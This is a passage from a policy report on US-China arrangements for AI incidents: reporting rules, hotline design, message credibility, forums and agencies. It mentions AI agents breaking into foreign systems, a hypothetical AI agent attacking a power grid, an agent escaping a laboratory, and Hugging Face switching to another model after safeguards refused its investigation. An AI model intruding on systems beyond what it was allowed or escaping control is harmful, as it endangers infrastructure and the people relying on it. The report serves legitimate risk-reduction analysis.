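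Public health has the most exact rule. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox, to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

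The four questions in an AI version could be whether the harm or breach was serious, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether the same thing could happen in other countries, and whether another government might mistake the event for an attack. The Medicare break-in would get a yes on at least three. The false tip would get a yes on two, unexpected behaviour and the chance of repetition, so it would go to foreign governments within a day, which seems excessive. The parties could fix this by requiring a yes on seriousness and on one other question.

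China's handling of the first COVID-19 cases showed how the reporting rule in the International Health Regulations can fail. WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply. Governments have also suffered for reporting honestly. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

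### When a government would rather stay silent

Governments hide embarrassing events, as the Soviet Union, China and Russia did in the cases above. The usual argument for expecting them to report anyway is that others will find out, because radiation drifts across borders and infected people board planes. A government that expects exposure has a reason to report first, while it can still give its own account.

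This answer is weaker for AI. Australia did not notice the agent in its portal, and the Philadelphia police did not notice the false tip. Only the developer found these events, when it checked its own logs weeks later. A company and its government could probably keep such an event secret if both wanted to.

The parties can still make it less likely that incidents go unreported. They can accept reports from users and victims, as Wong proposed, so that the developer's government is not the only source. They can copy the International Health Regulations, which let WHO act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm or deny it. They can also agree not to respond to a report with sanctions, since a country that expects to be punished as South Africa was will delay reporting as long as it can. Domestic laws that protect employees who speak out, such as California's, make it harder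 for a company to keep an incident secret.

Even with a reporting agreement, some incidents will stay hidden, mainly those that happen inside a company or military laboratory and have no victim elsewhere. An agreement can best reveal incidents in which one country's AI system has accessed another country's systems, because both sides have some evidence of them. These incidents are also the most likely to look like an attack.

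## Crisis communication between governments

Crisis communication is contact between governments during an event whose cause or intent one of them may misread. For example, if an AI agent from one country breaks into another country's systems, the affected government may have to choose a response long before anyone has written an incident report. A crisis message can be short and partly wrong, but it has to arrive before the recipient acts on a mistaken belief. An incident report comes later and should be complete enough for others to learn from. Regular dialogue follows a timetable and lets officials agree on procedures and meet the people they may have to call in a crisis.

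An incident report was enough for the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, because the AI agent had stopped long before Australia heard of it and there was no sign that the Australian government was considering retaliation. But if an American AI agent were shutting down power stations in China, the Chinese government would need to hear within hours that the US government had not ordered it.

Governments might have only minutes to respond to an attack on a military network. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported a warning from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a member of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Jiang said that automated defences could start a conflict by themselves. One country's system could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could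 mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The danger is greater if the network also serves nuclear forces. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, pointed out that the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 leaves open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks.

AI can also mislead a government about events in the physical world. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relayed a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. An interception might not have led to war, despite Biddle's title, but Beijing would have had no way of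 knowing that the Americans were acting on a faulty report.

### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. The two governments opened a direct link in August 1963. It was a pair of teleprinters, machines that print what somebody types at the other end, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to find faults before a leader needed the line.

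On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the scene, and Soviet commanders could have thought they were going to bomb Egypt, a Soviet ally. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could watch what the American forces did, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on his word.

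The 1963 agreement did not oblige either side to use the link. In September 1971, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They promised the same if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. The duty to notify applied even if nobody yet knew who was interfering with a radar. An AI agreement would also need to require notification before the cause is known, because the cause is often the last thing investigators learn about an AI incident.

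American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other dangerously closely. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two governments banned mock attacks on each other's ships, agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres, and arranged to exchange information about collisions through naval attachés. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and kept meeting when relations soured in the early 1980s. Rules like these reduce how often governments need a hotline. An agreed way for AI agents to identify themselves and their operators on foreign networks could work like the ships' signals, at least for agents whose operators have nothing to hide.

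The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine messages, such as missile-launch notices. Their staff exchange these in standard formats at any hour. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The new service was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but in 2016 the Obama administration also used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. Al-Sayed thinks setting up a similar centre for AI would also help because governments would have to settle technical and organisational questions before they could design its message formats.

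### The parts of a working channel

Each government needs a contact office with staff on duty day and night who know whom to alert. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and feared it was a missile from an American submarine. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. An AI contact office would need current numbers for the army's cyber command, the main power companies and the leading AI developers.

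Duty officers should also have the authority to acknowledge a message, ask for a missing fact and send technical details on an approved form without waiting for a minister. If every message needs a minister's approval, the other government may hear nothing for a day and assume the worst. Any statement about intent or blame should come from someone more senior than the duty officer.

The two offices should have at least two links that share no cable or power supply, since the event they are discussing may have disabled one of them. An intruder inside the network could also read or alter messages. The 1963 link encrypted messages with random keys that each side delivered to the other through its embassy and used only once. No advance in mathematics can break such a cipher if both sides keep the keys secret, an advantage given the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in other methods.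 One memory stick could hold enough key for decades of short messages.

A standard form reduces the risk of mistranslation, but the governments have to agree on its terms in advance. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI *anquan* incident" could be a malfunction or an attack. The form should have separate fields for what happened, whether it is continuing, whether the sender believes it was deliberate, and how confident the sender is. Each side should write in its own language, as on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the original should be the official text.

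To decide whether to send an alert, a government need only ask whether the event is causing serious harm or could soon do so, and whether the other government might think somebody had ordered it. The recipient should confirm within about fifteen minutes that a person has read the message. Both offices should practise this every week with harmless messages, and a few times a year with an unannounced exercise when it is the middle of the night for one side.

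The governments also need to agree on what to do after an alert. For example, both could promise to preserve relevant logs, set a time for the next message, and give warning before acting inside the other's networks. The last promise would be the hardest to obtain, because a warning could help a guilty party hide evidence.

### The Provisional Recommendations of July 2026

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, is the most detailed public proposal for such a channel. It came out two months before the two governments agreed to create one. Elmgren and Koh present conclusions from research at IAPS, the think tank where Guest and Williams wrote their brief on track II talks. They call the conclusions provisional and ask for comments.

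They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and so endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, stolen weights that spread uncontrollably, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It would also exclude the Medicare break-in and the false murder tip, so it is much narrower than the definitions used for incident reporting.

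The existing lines between the two countries have four weaknesses, according to Elmgren and Koh. They are slow: the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The people who answer them lack the expertise to judge an AI incident. Neither government has definitions or procedures to follow. Beijing has also let political quarrels interrupt their use. The new channel would follow seven principles:

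- It would be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
- It would carry only technical information about incidents, with regular exchanges between emergencies to keep it in working order.
- Its use would be voluntary, and neither side would take on enforceable commitments or gain a one-sided advantage.
- It would deal with shared risks, such as malfunction, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go elsewhere.
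- Both governments would formally recognise it, fund it and provide for its renewal.
- Civilian agencies would run it, since political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.
- The parties could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works. The State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. Elmgren and Koh chose the word "notification" over "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a regulatory duty.

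They expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, but answer that neither side can demand concessions for a channel that both want. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos appears to have changed the administration's approach to frontier risks. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". They concede that neither government has a good system for learning about incidents at home, but would start building the channel anyway because it will take time.

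The weakest part of the design is that it excludes hostile acts by states. In the first hours of an incident, when the channel would be most useful, neither government may know whether a state was responsible. Officials should be able to use the channel for any event of unclear origin, and move to other channels once they are confident that the other government is behind it. Keeping blame out of the messages is more practical than excluding hostile acts, because one side can say which server an attack is coming from without saying who it thinks is using it.

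*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a regular forum to support such a channel. The forum would define risks and incidents, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that collides with a ship, would be left to the existing defence channels. The model for the forum is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren take this as evidence that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks have lasted, but with gaps. China suspended them, along with other talks, over Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024.

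### What the September agreement leaves open

Trump and Xi agreed in September to establish an incident channel but left almost all of these design questions open. By early December, the two governments had not publicly said who would staff it, what would count as an incident, whether it would carry voice or text, whether it would cover military systems, or how quickly the recipient should reply.

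Christopher LaRoche used the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an argument summarised by EconoTimes. He argued that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents call for an alert or how the recipient should react. Even with a crisis line in place, one side could then misread a technical event as an attack. Suppose Beijing sends an alert about an AI agent that has escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Without agreed rules, American officials might treat the alert as a courtesy, an admission of fault or a cover story, and respond very differently in each case.

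*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a September analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Moscow and Washington developed one by testing their hotline every hour. If a US-China channel went unused until the first emergency, the people at each end would never have dealt with each other. Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw promise in designated crisis protocols, though mistrust remains an obstacle.

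Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, which succeeds if it makes accidental escalation less likely. That test is fair, but an empty channel cannot meet it. The governments could fill most of the gaps with a two-page protocol and a list of telephone numbers, without waiting for another summit.

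### Twenty-four hours without power

Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a hypothetical attack in which a non-state actor uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, and influential Americans blame China. The newsletter based the scenario on OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, which did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI admitted responsibility. A version of the scenario with invented details shows what each government would have to decide.

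At 6 p.m. on Tuesday 12 January 2027 in Washington, 7 a.m. on Wednesday in Beijing, circuit breakers open at eleven substations in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Two million people lose power in freezing weather. Engineers first suspect ice, but by 7 p.m. they have found that somebody is sending hundreds of commands a minute through a maintenance account and changing tactics whenever they block one. It looks like the work of an AI agent. Some of the traffic comes from rented servers in Guizhou, in south-western China, and the agent appears to use a Chinese open-weight model.

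None of this identifies the attacker, because anyone can download the model and rent a server with a credit card. The defenders may be using a Chinese model too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because safeguards on the American models it tried first had blocked the work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

At 7:30 p.m. American officials send Beijing their first message. They give the time and place of the power cut and the addresses in Guizhou, say that the United States has not concluded who is responsible, and ask Beijing to identify and stop the traffic. They promise another message at 9:30. They leave out the flaw in the utility's software and any intelligence about the attackers. The duty officer in Beijing acknowledges the message eleven minutes later.

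Chinese officials now want to deny involvement, but at 8:45 a.m. they cannot know whether a company, a university or one of their own military units is running the agent. If they deny it and are wrong, US officials will doubt their later statements. Their best reply is that they are investigating, have told the hosting company to preserve its records, and will write again by 1 p.m. Beijing time.

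By 9 p.m. in Washington, members of Congress are on television calling the power cut an act of war. The military offers to disable the Guizhou servers remotely, but Chinese monitors would see an American intrusion and might take it for the start of a larger attack. Washington decides to block the traffic on American networks only, and says so in its 9:30 message. It doesn't promise to leave the servers alone later, because the president wants to keep that option.

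Just before midnight, Chinese police disconnect the servers. Beijing sends the exact time and a list of other machines the servers had contacted, including several in a Texas data centre. It adds that the customer used a false identity and paid in cryptocurrency. American engineers confirm that the traffic from Guizhou stopped at that minute, and the FBI sends agents to Texas.

The attack resumes at 3 a.m. from servers in Texas and Brazil. Beijing could still be responsible, since a government can rent servers abroad as easily as a criminal can. The FBI already has the addresses and shuts down the Texan machines within an hour. Brazil is not part of the channel, so the State Department has to phone around to find the right official in Brasília, and the Brazilian servers stay up until 8 a.m. Most homes have power again by noon. At 2 p.m. the utility receives a ransom demand that quotes commands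 only the intruder could know.

At 6 p.m. on Wednesday, both governments agree that the emergency is over. The US government says it has not concluded who was responsible, and the Chinese government says it will keep the disconnected machines for investigators. The remaining details go in an incident report two days later.

### What a message can prove

Jiang suggests that a government could use a hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other side treats it as deliberate. The recipient can check some of these messages much better than others.

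| Message | What the recipient can check | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not order this." | Almost nothing at the time | The whole claim |
| "One of our companies lost control of an agent." | Whether the agent stops when the company says it will; later, the company's logs | Whether officials knew or approved |
| "We disconnected the servers at 11:52 p.m." | Whether the traffic stopped at that minute | Whether the sender had controlled the servers all along |
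| "Criminals stole this model last month." | Whether a hash recorded at the time matches the copy in use | Whether the sender staged the theft |
| "We are blocking traffic only on our own networks." | Whether intrusions appear elsewhere | What the sender is preparing |

Some rough arithmetic shows why actions count for more than denials. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30% chance that Beijing ordered the attack. A guilty government would deny it 90% of the time, and an innocent one 95% of the time. After a denial, the chance of guilt is:

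(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29

The denial has hardly changed anything. Now suppose Beijing disconnects the servers within hours and provides addresses that lead to more of them. If an innocent government would do this 60% of the time and a guilty one 10%, the chance falls much further:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.07

The percentages are invented, and real analysts would dispute all of them. But a government that wants to be believed should choose actions that would harm or embarrass it if it were lying. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days. Nobody died, but Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. India later dismissed three air force officers, which made its account of an accident more believable, but a prompt call would have been more useful while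 Pakistan was deciding how to respond.

A government could also use the channel to deceive. In 1962, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, used his private contact with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, to pass on assurances that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. American spy planes photographed offensive missiles there that October. Soviet diplomats told the same lie in other ways, but a leader who trusted the private contact might have stopped looking for missiles. An attacker could likewise delay the other government's response by several hours by falsely saying that an incident was "under investigation".

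The recipient should therefore keep defending itself regardless of the message. It should compare the claims with its own evidence and ask for something it can test, such as the exact minute when traffic will stop. It should ignore any request to switch off monitoring or to explain how it detected an attack. If a claim turns out to be false, officials should record this, tell the sender through the channel, and give the sender's next claim less weight. Closing the channel as punishment would mostly hurt the side that needs information.

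A third party might forge a message, perhaps by using AI to imitate an official's voice. Encrypted text with keys exchanged in person is much harder to fake than a telephone call. If a message could lead to the use of force, the duty officer should also confirm it over the second link.

### Whether Beijing would answer

The United States and China have had a presidential telephone link since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but China has often been slow to answer American calls or has refused them. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin, China's leader, refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. Elmgren and Koh write that a hotline call went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland (2026) report in *Seatbelts for Speeders*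 that the Chinese foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer the American ambassador. The two accounts may describe different calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart because, his ministry said, the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

The equipment worked, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Fortune (2023) that the two countries disagree about what a military hotline is for. Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want one to talk their way out of the consequences of their provocations. Freeman and McFarland write that, on this view, a hotline is like a seatbelt for speeders. They add that Chinese strategists see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and that junior officials who talk to foreigners risk accusations of disloyalty.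 Nobody wants to reply until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days.

Beijing did take a call on 30 October 2020, when it feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, rang his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He called again shortly after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) recounts. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, which had passed China's fears on to the Pentagon, for the first call's success.

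These cases suggest that Beijing answers when it wants reassurance but not when it feels wronged. In the grid scenario, China would have good reason to reply, because it would be the suspect and could clear itself. If an American agent had damaged a hospital in Hunan, Beijing might prefer to delay its reply. An American message could still be useful, since Chinese officials can read and act on it without replying. A text message would be more likely to reach them than a call, which somebody has to accept.

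Freeman and McFarland favour a text line for much the same reason. They cite Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, who suggests letting the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese officer could do that without taking a political position. Freeman and McFarland also recommend quiet, regular meetings, and an American coordinator who stays in post when administrations change. They would not rely on any line in a crisis, and say American planners should assume that Beijing may not answer and should not treat its silence as evidence of guilt.

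### When events outrun officials

Once an AI agent controls a power grid's circuit breakers, it can open hundreds of them before anyone picks up a telephone, so a crisis channel cannot prevent the first damage at that point. The channel can still help prevent retaliation, because people still make that decision and usually take longer. Breaking in also takes time. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through a well-protected network. A company that notices its agent misbehaving in the third hour can stop it and warn the target's government before the power goes out.

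The case Jiang describes is harder, because two automated defences could attack each other within seconds. No message would arrive in time, so the governments would have to set limits beforehand. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, whose proposals Baptista and Chen also reported, wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Automated defences could still block traffic and isolate machines at home. Neither side could easily verify that the other's software complied, but each would have its own reason to adopt the rule, since no government wants its own software to start a war.

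The slowest step in crisis communication may be between a company and its own government. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers worked because governments owned the missiles and knew when they would launch them. Al-Sayed points out that private companies do most frontier AI research, and that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. If a company took as long as OpenAI did to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, Washington and Beijing would have nothing to tell each other until long after the crisis, however good the line between them. Each developer of a frontier model should have a duty officer with the authority to stop an agent at any hour and a direct number for the government's contact office.

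## Which forum and which agencies would run the measures

In the blackout scenario, American officials had a direct line to Beijing but had to call around to find the right person in Brasília. A two-country arrangement can work quickly, but other countries get no warning unless someone thinks to call them. Trump and Xi chose a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The other measures may belong in other forums, and neither government has a single office that could run them all.

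### Two countries, a few, or all of them

A bilateral forum has two members, in this case the United States and China. A small group consists of states whose companies build frontier models or whose institutes can test them. A universal forum, such as the United Nations, is open to every state.

Larger forums are slower, because more governments have to agree, and they are worse at keeping secrets. Suppose each government that receives a confidential notice has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. With 30 recipients, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and with all 192 other members of the UN it is 98%. The 2% is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with each added recipient whatever the true figure. Smaller forums have less legitimacy, because the countries they leave out still bear much of the risk. For example, an AI agent built in California or Hangzhou can break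 into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, but Kenya has no frontier developer and so cannot offer to restrain one in return for protection.

Crisis communication works best between two countries, because messages have to arrive within minutes and neither government wants third parties watching while it works out whether the other has attacked it. Other countries mainly need to know whom to call. A shared directory listing one staffed contact office per country would have saved the State Department hours in the Brazilian part of the scenario.

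Release notification should also start between the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, because competitors would value the dates in a notice. But hospitals and utilities in every country need time to prepare. Each government could send the other a detailed notice and give all countries a shorter warning a week before an open-weight release.

A small group makes more sense for testing because few governments employ people who can do it. Most of those governments already belong to NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes, but China does not. The American and Chinese institutes could start by comparing their testing with each other, perhaps with Singapore as organiser, and leave Chinese membership for later.

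A small group could also write the minimum standard for protecting weights, because the standard matters mainly to countries whose companies have weights worth stealing. But a thief could use a stolen model against anyone, so warnings of theft should go to every country.

Incident reporting has the strongest case for wide membership. As the Medicare break-in showed, the affected country needs the details of an incident, and all the others can learn from it. But a universal body might take years to agree on a form, so a voluntary scheme that any country may join, like the pilot Singapore proposed, is a better way to begin.

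### The call from Norway and Finland

In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three arms-company bosses had announced they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that warnings from inside the AI industry had prompted him to contact other leaders. On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal.

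The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatures, from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Six of the countries are Nordic or Baltic, and the others are Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 2 November the total was about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

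The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

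The list therefore includes testing and incident reporting but not release notification or the protection of model weights. The closest it comes to crisis communication is the idea of convening states. The leaders did not define a serious incident, set a threshold, or specify what states should do once convened. They addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The two governments with the most frontier developers had not signed.

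Norway and Finland hosted a leaders' video meeting on 28 October, where Singapore presented its incident-reporting pilot. The meeting ended without a timetable for further work. But Norway will make the safety of frontier models its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

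The most concrete follow-up came from a smaller meeting in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with four civil-society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared public repository. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) adds that they pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. OpenAI's and Anthropic's participation is still useful, because they have the models and the logs, and neither company is headquartered in any of the six countries.

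Technical staff can make progress on testing methods while their governments still disagree about limits. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to set red lines for severe AI risks and to have their institutes develop compatible tests, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported. The institutes began testing models together, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed red lines.

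### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The Trump administration does not want new bodies to oversee AI, a White House official said before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The meeting was the first in a series leading to the Miami summit in December. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments cite its agreed wording when they make rules at home. If that wording opposed international oversight, the Norwegian and Finnish campaign would be harder.

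The American position is less of an obstacle to the five measures than it appears, because a hotline, a notice between governments or an exchange of testing methods does not create a body with the power to write rules for American companies. The institution that the September call asked UN members to explore might have that power, and the United States would probably oppose it.

China prefers the UN and organisations it leads itself. Asia Society lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, an action plan from July 2025, and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, which Xi promoted in person at APEC in November 2025. Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and many poorer countries share China's complaint that a few rich ones control the technology. China's preference is sincere, but it also serves China's interests, because the United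 States would find it hard to write the rules in these forums. China still accepted a bilateral channel.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence in an annual report but do not tell governments what to do. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all governments and other interested parties. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so neither could discuss automated military defences that mistake each other for attackers. The panel would be a good place to publish the lessons of incidents, but neither body could keep a release notice secret.

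The G7's members are the United States and six close allies, so they could discuss test results that no American official would send to Beijing. They could also agree on common forms and definitions, but presenting the finished text to China would confirm Cai Cuihong's complaint about rules the United States had written alone.

Britain may try to connect these groups. It takes over the G20 presidency after the United States, and Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. China and the United States are both G20 members. In November Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent for their testing bodies to explore sharing methods and knowledge of advanced models' risks. The statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. EU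 leaders will return to AI governance in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to work on AI incidents only in their bilateral dialogue. The two governments could write their forms so that other countries can adopt them later without waiting for a larger forum to approve them.

### Knowledge in one office, authority in another

Asia Society argues that mistrust is not the only thing holding back the talks. In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model have little power, and the agencies with power lack the specialists. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The main jobs are spread across many offices:

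| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department and its laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other institutes |
| Judging threats | National Security Agency, the cyber agencies and other intelligence services | Ministries of state security and public security; the military |
| Deciding on release | No general authority; Commerce can use export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China, for services open to the public |
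| Industrial policy | Commerce | National Development and Reform Commission; industry ministry |
| Talking to the other side | Treasury, which leads; State | Foreign ministry; Vice-Premier He Lifeng through the trade talks |

CAISI has the largest group of frontier-model testers in the US government. It works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The assessment of Kimi K3 that it conducted with the British institute still came out in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Even so, a Chinese counterpart might reasonably wonder whether CAISI could keep a promise to share results.

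Trump has authorized Bessent to lead the talks, but Bessent has only a small staff, and the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy. The National Security Agency has the expertise and influence to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also attacks foreign networks, which makes it a poor partner for the first exchanges with China. The State Department has an arms-control bureau whose job includes preventing escalation, but it does not test models.

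The Energy Department may be the most useful of the agencies that people tend to overlook. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse might be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither country wants such abilities to spread and each accuses the other of hacking. That is a good reason to make such misuse the subject of the first technical exchange. The incident channel still has to cover cyberattacks, because they are the most likely reason for anyone to use it.

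China's foreign ministry speaks for the country abroad, depends on outside experts for technical advice, and cannot give orders to the internet regulator, state planners or the army. The main network of Chinese safety researchers, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), includes institutes that test models but runs no tests itself. CAISI would therefore be dealing with a network that has no authority over its members' results. One leading member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on an American export blacklist.

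The two sides could work from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre issued in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it introduces a system for grading risks. American officials could compare those grades with their own before proposing new ones.

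The wrong people attended the 2024 Geneva talks. McGuire says the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, while Asia Society describes the American delegates as generalists too, drawn from the White House and State Department. On either account, nobody in the room both understood frontier models and had authority over them. The American half of the arrangement then disappeared when the administration changed.

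Each president could name a coordinator with the right to call on every agency in the table, because creating a new agency in each country would take too long. The coordinator would need a deputy who stays when the government changes, and a small office with staff on loan from the testing, security and diplomatic agencies. In China, the coordinator would also need a direct route to the top leadership. Asia Society identifies Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as an important figure because he sits above the internet regulator and helps run the party's national security commission.

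### What companies may agree among themselves

These offices would have little to exchange unless companies supplied early access to models, release dates, incident logs and a duty officer who can stop an AI agent. Governments can ask each company for these separately. If the companies agree on some of them among themselves, they may break the law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Anyone injured can sue for three times the damage.

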